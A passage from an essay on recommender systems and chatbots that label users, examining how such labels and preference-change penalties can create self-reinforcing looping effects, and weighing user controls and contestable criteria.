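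Both proposals face practical problems. Brown notes that many users see little value in the controls platforms now offer, and that engineers still lack good ways to explain the most complex recommenders. He adds that control can hinder self-discovery. If Spotify had played only what House asked for, she might never have seen the playlist. He suggests that a recommender could instead show people which groups' tastes they seem to share and let them choose whether to get more of the same.

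This would probably weaken some loops and start others. If a chatbot had wrongly classified a user as preferring short answers, the user could correct the mistake in seconds, rather than the category going untested for a year. But visible labels can also change how people describe themselves. In the advertising experiments, this happened only when people thought the label came from their own behaviour. An honest explanation would therefore protect Farah, whose posts came from her location, but might have a stronger effect on someone whose recommendations did reflect their viewing. Brown's suggested question could have this effect too, because it tells people whose tastes they share just before asking them to choose.

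A platform could reduce this risk by describing what people did instead of labelling them. "You finished four cookery videos this week" is easier to check than "You are a food lover", and gives people less to live up to. Nobody appears to have compared the two wordings in a recommender.

Editing creates another kind of loop. Someone might add "classical music" to their interests because they want to learn to enjoy it. The site would then play more of it, which might make the label true. The category would be self-fulfilling, but the person chose it and could delete it, so this loop is much closer to Callard's aspiration than to what happened to Elsa.

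### Could the penalty's own categories loop?

A penalty has to separate acceptable changes in preference from unacceptable ones. Organisations have begun to make similar distinctions about AI influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, uses a classifier to check whether an AI changed a user's judgements in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) sets out a training framework in which organisations define criteria for telling legitimate influence from manipulation, monitor interactions against them, and review complaints.

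Neither work argues that this sorting could itself produce a looping effect. That possibility is an inference from Hacking's account, but most of the elements he listed would be present: a classification, experts to apply it and users whose changes it describes. If a company also revised its criteria in response to what users said, that could complete the loop.

Suppose a platform approves a change in taste if more than half of people endorse it, and it calls approved changes healthy and rejected ones unhealthy. Without a label, 60% of people would endorse each of two changes. Calling a change healthy raises that to 80%, and calling it unhealthy lowers it to 40%. If the platform starts by approving one change and rejecting the other at random, its surveys will support both decisions, even though most people would have endorsed either change without a label.

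Keeping the labels secret would not solve the problem. If the system prevents every change it classifies as unacceptable, nobody will be able to say they are glad they changed in one of those ways. The company will then have no evidence against its classification, just as a company whose chatbot sends only short answers never learns that someone wanted a long one.

People might also rebel, as gay people did against the doctors who defined homosexuality as a medical condition. A penalty based on those doctors' criteria would have counted House's self-discovery as harm. A company that expects to make such mistakes should let people contest its criteria, and should sometimes allow changes that the criteria forbid, at least when they are easy to reverse.

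This possibility is also a reason to test how a change came about rather than whether people endorse it. Calling a change healthy may affect whether people approve of it, but it has much less effect on whether they could see what the system was doing and stop it. People may still disagree about how much control is enough, and they may use their controls less when they trust the label.
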